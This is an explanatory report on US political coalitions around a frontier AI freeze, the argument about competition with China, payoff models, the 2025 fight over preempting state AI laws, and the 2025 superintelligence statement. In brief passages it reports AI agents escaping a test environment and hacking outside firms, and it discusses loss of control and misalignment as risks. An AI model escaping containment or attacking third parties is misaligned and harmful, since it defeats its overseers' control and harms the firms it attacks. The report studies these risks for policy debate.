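# US coalitions for and against a frontier AI freeze, and the argument about competition with China

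## What a frontier AI freeze is and why opponents say China would win

A frontier AI freeze is a halt to developing AI models beyond a stated level of capability, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time, and a small number of mostly American companies build them. Supporters of a freeze fear that these models are improving faster than anyone can learn to control them, or faster than society can adapt. Since 2023, the most common reply in the United States has been that China would keep developing AI and take the lead. This reply, called the China argument here, comes up in votes in Congress, company statements, election campaigns and opinion polls.

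The argument about competition with China is a much stronger objection to some kinds of pause than to others. Proposals differ in how much they would stop. Under a freeze, companies could keep selling and studying their existing models but could not train anything stronger. Under a slowdown, which its supporters often call "pacing", models would keep improving without a fixed limit, but more slowly.

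Proposals also differ in whom they bind. A unilateral pause binds one country or company, whatever others do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had paused model training in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside firms, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A verified mutual pause would bind the United States, China and the leading companies, with a way to check that each complies, so it would stop Chinese training runs as well as American ones.

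### The open letter of March 2023

The idea reached a wide public through an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risk. The letter, dated 22 March and released a week later, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at first, including Elon Musk (whose position had changed by 2026), the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the author Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang and some engineers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current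 AI, signed too, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* from his institute, Mila.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes a fairly narrow six-month pause, under which most research and all products already on the market could continue. It suggests a ceiling on the computing power used in a training run, because that is a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is and the ceiling would affect only a few companies. As a precedent, it cites scientists' halt to recombinant-DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference, which set rules for resuming them. The institute conceded that governing AI would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would build the political will for it. It also argued that six months was not long enough for foreign rivals to catch up.

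Senator Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who led the Senate's AI caucus, disagreed with the letter the day it came out. He said in Fox News' *Musk’s push to halt AI development makes no sense* that unless China's Communist Party would "show evidence that they're going to do the same thing", the United States would restrict itself for six months while China did not, and might end up six months to a year behind. He also doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on rival countries. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, expected adversaries to keep developing AI anyway.

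The parties had not yet taken opposing positions. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, and JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, both urged caution. Vance said he was inclined to agree with Musk and Wozniak because they knew the industry. As vice-president, he has since warned that a pause for safety's sake could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

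On 19 April 2023, three weeks after the letter, Rounds questioned experts about a pause at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He asked whether other countries would even consider taking a break, and what would happen if America slowed down alone. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation with large government contracts, thought a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to arrange and saw no clear plan for using the time. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, asked what would be different after "five months and 29 days", apart from the adversary gaining an advantage. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity company Shift5, called a pause impracticable and said the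 United States would give up its say over ethics and norms if it stopped developing AI.

Nobody on the panel argued for the letter. Two of the three witnesses ran companies that sell defence technology, and Sankar used his testimony to urge the Pentagon to buy far more commercial AI. Matheny's position was less one-sided than the headlines suggested. He wanted licences for powerful models, mandatory reports of large training runs, and limits on what companies could share freely. When another senator asked what kept him up at night, he volunteered that he thought the strongest argument for a pause was that American labs needed time to secure their models against theft by adversaries. That argument uses competition with China as a reason to pause. Fox News reported that week that Washington had largely ignored the idea of a pause, and that both senators and witnesses preferred regulation.

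### Four premises

Rounds and the witnesses ran several claims together. Later participants in the debate have accepted some of them and rejected others, so it helps to have them apart:

1. China would not stop.
2. China would overtake the United States during the pause.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that the pause averts.
4. Nobody can get a verifiable agreement in time.

To argue against a unilateral pause, an opponent need only claim that China would keep developing AI, that it would overtake the United States, and that its lead would be harmful. To rule out a mutual pause as well, the opponent must also claim that verification would fail. A person can therefore believe everything Rounds said about Beijing and still want a treaty. Someone who doubts only that China would overtake the United States has reason to favour a short pause by the United States alone.

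The easiest premise to believe is that Chinese developers would keep going, since an American law would not bind them. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable people.

Academic critics have mostly disputed a stronger claim, that China is racing the United States to AGI or to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The best-known critique is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He finds that this stronger claim is made almost only in the West and that it misdescribes how people in China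 think about AI. In his view, the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them headquartered in the United States.

Much of the evidence comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article that draws on later work with Ó hÉigeartaigh. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention exploring paths to general AI, in cautious terms. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state drive for AGI would require. Chinese funding is also much smaller. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise conclude that China does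 not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no race to AGI was under way, though the rhetoric was moving in that direction.

This is decent evidence about Chinese policy, but it does not show that China would stop. Chinese companies produce a better model every few months, and they can do that without a national plan for superintelligence. The critics' evidence is relevant to how fast China would move, because a country that is not trying hard to win may not speed up when its rival stops.

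Another criticism, made by Ó hÉigeartaigh, is that many prominent promoters of the race story stand to gain from it through investment and looser rules. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government; one official later decided this was a sales pitch. It also reports that in 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a state bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) extends the point to domestic policy in general, arguing that talk of an arms race has led politicians to sacrifice regulation.

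People's motives for making a claim don't settle whether it is true, and the critics also have funders. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation long concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The more serious worry is that telling the story could make it true. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

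In 2023 the institute argued that six months was too short for China to overtake the United States, but that argument is now much harder to rely on. Estimates from late 2026 put the best Chinese models that anyone can download between three and seven months behind the best American ones, depending on the measure. Opponents of a pause can fairly say that a long one would erase a gap of that size. Supporters can point to the American lead in hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Overtaking is also harder than catching up, because a developer that passes the leader can no longer learn from the leader's published results or the models it sells access to. Matheny made a related point in 2023 when he said the dangerous models he feared would most likely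 be stolen from America or built with American technology.

The third premise compares two things nobody has seen, and people who agree about everything else disagree about it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives perhaps its strongest version in an essay that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises. Without denying that advanced AI could escape human control, Amodei argues that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would handle that risk less carefully than American companies. If those projects did keep control of their AI, he argues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. On this view, the danger would arrive even if American companies stopped. Sankar's worry in 2023 was more about values. He told the subcommittee that China already required generative models to "display socialist characteristics" and that such a model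 might become the world's standard.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the argument that a lead would bring domination is mostly missing. It would have to specify what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last, since a country with higher benchmark scores still needs minerals, factories and a way to get drones to a battlefield. He also accuses Amodei of suggesting in one part of the essay that AI might escape human control, then assuming in another that it would obey Beijing. That is a little unfair, since the passage he quotes allows for both outcomes. His objection that a large American lead is not safe either is harder to dismiss. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

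Rendall and colleagues emphasize the danger a freeze would avert. They argue that a country in an AI race risks losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control to the technology itself. If a superintelligence escaped control, it would matter very little which country had built it. Competitors in a hurry also cut corners on safety, which makes loss of control more likely. The disagreement is then about how probable loss of control is and how much an American pause would reduce that probability. The reduction may be small if China goes ahead with the same work.

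The last premise, that no verifiable agreement can come in time, has the most expert backing. Rendall and colleagues concede that AI, unlike missiles and aircraft, is not easy to count. Tests of what a model can do are also imprecise. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the two countries. Yet large training runs need large clusters of specialised chips, which are physical objects. In the hearing where he called a verifiable pause close to impossible, Matheny also asked for mandatory reports on big computing clusters, chips that can be throttled remotely, and research on built-in chip controls that would block the training of large unsafe models. An inspector checking a mutual pause would want much the same equipment. Matheny was not contradicting himself, because he wanted it for American security and most of it did not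 exist in 2023. Still, his list suggests that "impossible" described the tools and diplomacy of that spring, and both can change. By May 2026, as Transformer noted, the two governments were reportedly weighing official talks on AI.

### When mutual restraint is stable

Axios described the labs' position in July 2026 as a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. The description is accurate only if the payoffs follow that pattern.

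Suppose the United States and China each choose to pause or to race, and score the outcome as 0 if both pause. If only one races, let W be what it gains and F be what the pausing country loses by falling behind. Let D be the harm to each country from a disaster such as loss of control. The chance of that disaster is *a* if one country races and *b* if both do, and *b* is larger because there are more projects and less caution. Each cell gives the American payoff first.

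| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0, 0 | −F − *a*D, W − *a*D |
| United States races | W − *a*D, −F − *a*D | −*b*D, −*b*D |

If its rival pauses, a country does better by racing when W is greater than *a*D, meaning that the prize exceeds the expected harm from a disaster. If its rival races, the country does better by racing when F is greater than (*b* − *a*)D, meaning that the harm of falling behind exceeds the expected harm it would prevent by dropping out. This second condition is the third premise in symbols.

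Invented numbers show how the game changes. Set W and F at 10 and D at 100, and vary only the chance of disaster.

| Outcome for the United States | *a* = 5%, *b* = 10% | *a* = 15%, *b* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| United States races alone | 5 | −5 |
| Both race | −10 | −20 |
| United States pauses alone | −15 | −25 |

With the lower risks, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing beats pausing by 5 points for each country, whatever the other does, so both race and end up at −10 when they could have had 0. Neither could rely on a bare promise to pause, because each side gains by breaking it. An agreement would need penalties, or at least inspections quick enough to remove the gain from cheating.

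With the higher risks, racing alone scores −5 and pausing together scores 0, so a country that expects the other to pause has no reason to cheat. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual racing, since a country that expects the other to race still does better by racing (−20) than by pausing (−25). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. The outcome depends on what each country believes about the other. With these numbers, the United States should pause if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to pause. Verification is easier in this game because it only has to reassure two parties who both want the deal.

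Pausing alone can also be the best choice, but only if a second racer adds a lot of danger. If F is 10 and D is 100, the gap between *a* and *b* has to exceed ten percentage points. Supporters of a unilateral pause are in effect claiming that the gap is that large, or that falling behind would be much less harmful than their opponents think.

The players act on the risk as they see it. An official who regards superintelligence as science fiction puts *a* near zero and is playing a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk is. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to be this dismissive. The stable version requires both governments to take the danger seriously and to believe that the other does too.

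The same table fits two rival companies, except that a government can punish an American company that breaks a pause, while no comparable authority stands over the United States and China. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the real race is among American firms, the US government could end the domestic half of the dilemma by law. Opponents of a pause would answer that such a law would only make it easier for China to win, which again raises the question of how far ahead American companies are.

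### How long a lead would last

The loss F occurs only if China overtakes the US, and simple arithmetic shows when that would happen. Suppose the US leads by L months and pauses for P months, during which China advances at a fraction *r* of its normal speed. The US lead after the pause is L − *r*P months, and a negative result means China is ahead.

Two convenient estimates of L date from late 2026. Both measure the gap between the best closed models, which only their makers can run, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a broad index of capability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 93 days earlier, a gap of about 3 months.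 The gap was wider for cybersecurity skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, put another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, so 6.5 months is a fair midpoint. The table shows how much of L a six-month pause would leave.

| Lead before a six-month pause | Rival at full speed (*r* = 1) | Rival at half speed (*r* = 0.5) |
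|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, general capability) | 3 months behind | level |
| 6.5 months (Barry, cybersecurity) | half a month ahead | 3.5 months ahead |

Depending on which of these defensible figures is used, the same pause either loses the lead or leaves more than half of it. The longest pause that keeps the United States from falling behind is L divided by *r*, here 3 to 13 months. Amodei's condition, that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, is this limit with *r* set at 1. Rounds's upper figure from 2023 looks high by the same calculation. With the two countries starting level, a six-month pause could put the United States a year behind only if China doubled its speed or American labs took months to restart.

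A slowdown would reduce the American lead by less than a freeze. If American companies keep working at a fraction *s* of their normal speed, the lead afterwards is L − (*r* − *s*)P. If they worked at half speed for six months while a rival worked at full speed, a 3-month lead would disappear and a 6.5-month lead would shrink to 3.5 months. In a mutual pause that both sides keep, *r* and *s* are both zero and the lead does not change, so supporters of the China argument can accept such a pause without contradicting that argument.

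Nobody knows the value of *r*. It would fall if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, or if the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China, a step on which the hawks themselves disagree. It could rise above 1 if Beijing saw an American pause as an opportunity and spent heavily on AI.

L is less certain than the two numbers suggest, because other measurements of the same gap vary widely. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index, and the British government's AI Security Institute found four to seven months for cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. If the private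 tests are the better guide, the United States had a longer lead than the headline figures imply.

The estimates also change for reasons unrelated to labs' progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had appeared. The estimates also compare only published models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which could make the true American lead longer, or shorter if Chinese companies also have unreleased models. Finally, the estimates track open-weight models, whatever their country of origin, so they would miss a closed Chinese model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind and so trailed the Chinese one.

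The formula counts every month of progress equally. If AI systems come to do most of the research that produces their successors, three months of progress at the frontier could be worth more than a year of it was in 2023. A pause just before that point would then give up far more progress, and perhaps prevent far more harm, than an equally long pause at another time. A lead in models also doesn't measure how many chips a country has to run them on, or how well its factories and armed forces can use them.

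## The 2025 attempt to block state AI laws

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. They called the measure a moratorium, and sometimes a pause, but it would have frozen regulation, not AI development. The fight matters to the debate over a freeze because it led to a recorded Senate vote on a measure that supporters had defended with the China argument. They used a broader form of that argument, claiming that even ordinary regulation would slow American firms and help China.

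### A ban tied to broadband money

The ban began as a clause in H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill that President Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models", as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper. The clause also covered automated decision systems, such as software that recommends whom to hire. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports a late exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, largely on party lines. The bill also covered taxes and immigration, so the vote reveals little about support for the AI clause.

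The clause had to change in the Senate because Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority but restricts it to federal spending and revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal funding. His committee's 5 June version, described in Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, applied the ten-year ban to states that wanted part of a new $500 million. The money would have gone into the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending fast internet service.

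Cruz and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, never agreed on how much money was at stake. In Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), Cantwell says the condition could apply to the whole $42.45 billion broadband program, and Cruz denies it. The strength of the ban depended on who was right. If the condition covered only the new money, which was about 1% of the program, or at most $10 million per state on average, California could easily have turned it down to keep its AI laws, but few states could have turned down their entire broadband grant.

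The text gives Cantwell's reading some support. The last version, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that accepted any of the new money and then enforced an AI law, and it did not limit the penalty to the new money. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, Cantwell also warned that the Commerce Secretary could force states to take the new money.

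### Fifty sets of rules

The supporters' case started with compliance costs. In *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that AI products cross state lines, so a developer may have to satisfy every state at once. Large companies have hundreds of lawyers for this and startups do not, so the group said a patchwork of laws would protect the largest firms. A pause, it argued, would give Congress time to write a single national standard. The group's fact sheet ends with a warning about American leadership but doesn't mention China. Cruz and Trump added that whatever slows American companies helps Chinese ones catch up.

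That step could be sound, depending on how much state laws slow American developers. If the laws made them 5% slower for the full ten years while Chinese developers kept their pace, the United States would lose six months of its lead, as much as in a complete six-month freeze. With a 1% slowdown, it would lose about five weeks. Both percentages are invented. The state laws that came up most often in the debate dealt with deepfakes, robocalls, children's safety and performers' likenesses. They put no limit on training a frontier model, so their effect on the race with China was probably tiny.

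Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic opposed the ban, addressed the China argument in a later company statement. By then California had enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with revenue under $500 million. Amodei responded to the claim that such laws could give China the lead by saying that the real danger was selling American chips to Chinese data centers. He fears a Chinese lead as much as Cruz does, but they disagree about what would cause one.

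Opponents in Congress spent less time on China. They objected that the federal government had nothing to replace the state laws it would block. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass online privacy protections or bills against AI copies of performers, while the states had acted. In the Congressional Record for 26 June, a Democrat compared the ban to the failure to regulate social media and said there was no guarantee that Congress would act within ten years. Their objection has held up so far, as The Center Square reported in August 2026 that no federal AI framework had got out of committee in either chamber.

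The two sides also disagreed about what the ban covered. The American Innovators Network said it would apply only to laws that had not yet taken effect and that tried to control how developers design and train models. But both the House clause and the final Senate text barred the enforcement of existing laws as well as new ones, and the Senate text also covered rules on data handling, documentation and civil liability.

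### The coalition against the ban

Many of the opponents were Republicans defending their own states' powers. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter to Congress, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Senator Cantwell's side, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reports that more than 260 state lawmakers also wrote to Congress.

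Other opponents cared about particular harms. Bereaved parents appealed to lawmakers to remove the clause. The Writers Guild of America East and a media ministry of the United Church of Christ appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the risk to popular internet grants. AI safety advocates took part too, but the groups only had to agree on deleting one section of a bill, not on the danger from advanced AI or on China.

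The White House and much of the industry supported the ban on state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the ban as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed it.

### The vote of 1 July 2025

Just before the vote, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years. The new version exempted general laws on child safety online, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image or voice, provided they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies could have argued at length in court over that condition. Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

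Blackburn then withdrew her support. Cruz said on the Senate floor that Trump had called the deal "terrific" and that it would have passed easily. He blamed outside interests for its collapse. He said "Communist China" hated the deal, but offered no evidence for this, and he also blamed California's governor, a teachers' union leader and transgender groups. Cruz dropped the compromise and suggested a voice vote on removing the whole section, because many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn asked for a recorded vote.

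The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. All 47 Democrats and allied independents voted to remove it, as did 52 of the 53 Republicans, including Cruz. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep it. The rest of the bill passed the Senate 51 to 50 and the House 218 to 214, and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy.

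The margin exaggerates the opposition. After Cruz gave up, Republicans had nothing to gain by defending the clause, and the 99 votes include an unknown number of senators who would have accepted the five-year deal. Removing the ban needed at most four Republicans to vote with the Democrats. Cruz had an interest in claiming that the compromise would have passed, but nobody can check because the Senate never voted on it.

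The vote also did not show whether senators thought China would stop, overtake the United States or misuse a lead. Mike Rounds, who had rejected the 2023 pause letter on the grounds that China would not pause, voted to remove the ban. His positions were consistent, because a state law on deepfakes doesn't halt a training run. Cantwell celebrated the result by promising a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI". Most opponents of the ban still wanted to stay ahead of China, and they denied or ignored the claim that state laws endangered that goal.

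The vote shows that an appeal to competition with China can fail in the Senate, even when the president and the largest technology companies back it, if the policy it is used to defend threatens popular laws and the opposition is well organized. A proposal to pause AI development would lack most of the advantages that the ban's opponents had. It would not protect any state's existing laws or broadband grants, and the governors who fought the ban had not asked for a pause.

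### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of the ban tried again within five months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that Republicans were circulating new language. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was considering adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump was blunter about China than the startup lobby had been, posting that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race", as quoted by MeriTalk.

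The opposition also returned. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led 81 House Democrats in a letter of protest, and more than 280 state lawmakers, some of them Republicans, signed another. Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren, both Massachusetts Democrats, urged their party to vote against the entire defense bill if it contained the ban. The threat was serious because the defense bill, unlike the July budget bill, needed Democratic votes to pass the Senate. Congress left the ban out, this time without a recorded vote on it.

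Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December. In it he declared that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The order doesn't name China. Trump also justified the order by complaining that state laws reach beyond state borders and force ideological bias into models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

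A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works through lawsuits and money. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous. As far as federal law allowed, states on that list were to lose access to BEAD money left over after the administration cut the cost of building broadband networks. This brought back a version of the broadband condition that the Senate had removed in July. The order also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. It directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to explore ways of overriding state rules.

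Trump presented all this as a stopgap until a national standard existed, and asked his advisers to draft one for Congress. He told them the draft should not override state laws on child safety, one of the issues that had helped defeat the ban in the Senate. The order's legal force remains in dispute. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to override state AI laws since the order came out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

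### Federal proposals in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the administration's proposal, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short list of recommendations to Congress. In it, the administration conceded many of the points on which the ban had lost. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over their own use of AI.

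The White House conceded nothing on AI development. It argued in the document that states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". The White House thus used rivalry with other countries as a reason to block state laws on AI development, including those aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. It offered little to replace them. It did not want a new AI regulator, and its main request on frontier models was that national security agencies have the expertise to understand them.

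Blackburn had led the fight against one federal override of state AI laws, but by then she was negotiating the terms of another, which suggests that the 99 votes had settled little. On 18 March she released her own draft, the "Trump America AI Act". The law firm Alston & Bird found it broadly in line with the White House priorities, although it differed on copyright, developers' liability and Section 230.

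Later proposals offered more federal regulation in exchange for overriding the states. Jay Obernolte, the Republican critic of the 2023 pause letter, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill on 4 June. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

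By September, Cruz was discussing a much stronger bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and had published no text. This power would be much weaker than a freeze, since it would apply to one model at a time and to release, not training. Even so, Cruz, who wrote the 2025 ban, was now considering letting the government stop an American company's model while a Chinese competitor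 continued.

The state legislators whose laws were at risk had meanwhile gone further. On 3 September, five sponsors of frontier safety laws in New York, Illinois and California responded to reports of AI agents hacking real companies. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked all frontier labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the labs would negotiate together and outside parties could verify. It would last until safety progress had clearly overtaken capability progress. The legislators still wanted legislation, but they appealed to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

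The statement calls for a slowdown, and the five politicians who signed it were on the winning side of the 2025 fight. But all five are Democrats, and none of the Republican governors and attorneys general from the earlier coalition signed. The statement also does not mention China, so it does not address what happens if American labs agree to slow down and Chinese labs do not.

The November 2026 elections, in which AI investors funded super PACs that favor preemption, did not break the deadlock. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that the incoming members appear keen to regulate AI heavily, while Trump still prefers a light touch and can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono hopes the standoff will produce a modest federal law. Until Congress passes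 one, the states can keep enforcing their AI laws unless a court stops them.

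## The 2025 statement against superintelligence and its left-right supporters

On 22 October 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, called for a prohibition on building superintelligence. Scientists, retired officials, clergy, entertainers and right-wing broadcasters signed it. They were as mixed as the groups that defeated the ban on state AI laws, but those groups only had to agree on deleting one section of a bill, not on limiting AI development.

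In one sentence, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support building it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

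The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause on all training above the level of GPT-4. The 2025 statement would let companies keep training stronger models for years as long as none was superintelligent, but its prohibition might never end. The signers did not specify who would impose it, how an inspector would recognise a forbidden project, or whether the United States should go first. The text doesn't mention China, so people who want a treaty with Beijing and people who want to cut Beijing off from American technology could both sign it without compromising.

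The scientific condition would be hard to meet, because AI researchers disagree widely about the danger and the signers named no body that could declare a consensus. The public condition could keep the prohibition in place even after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, because voters could still refuse it if they expected it to take their jobs. It is also unclear which public has to agree, and nobody has explained how to measure public consent in China.

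Some signers do not think they asked for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had also signed the 2023 letter, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. His comment appears in the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which defines superintelligence more loosely than the statement does, as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A model might meet that definition well before it met the statement's, so anyone turning the demand into law would have to choose between them.

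### Who signed and what they fear

The statement had over 50,000 signatures when the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which described the signers as the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. The count later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. That total is small for a mass petition, so the statement's political value lies mostly in who signed it.

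The scientists mainly fear losing control of the technology. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of current AI methods, were among the first signers. Bengio said researchers must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a much higher standard than passing a safety test. He included harm from both deliberate misuse and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend.

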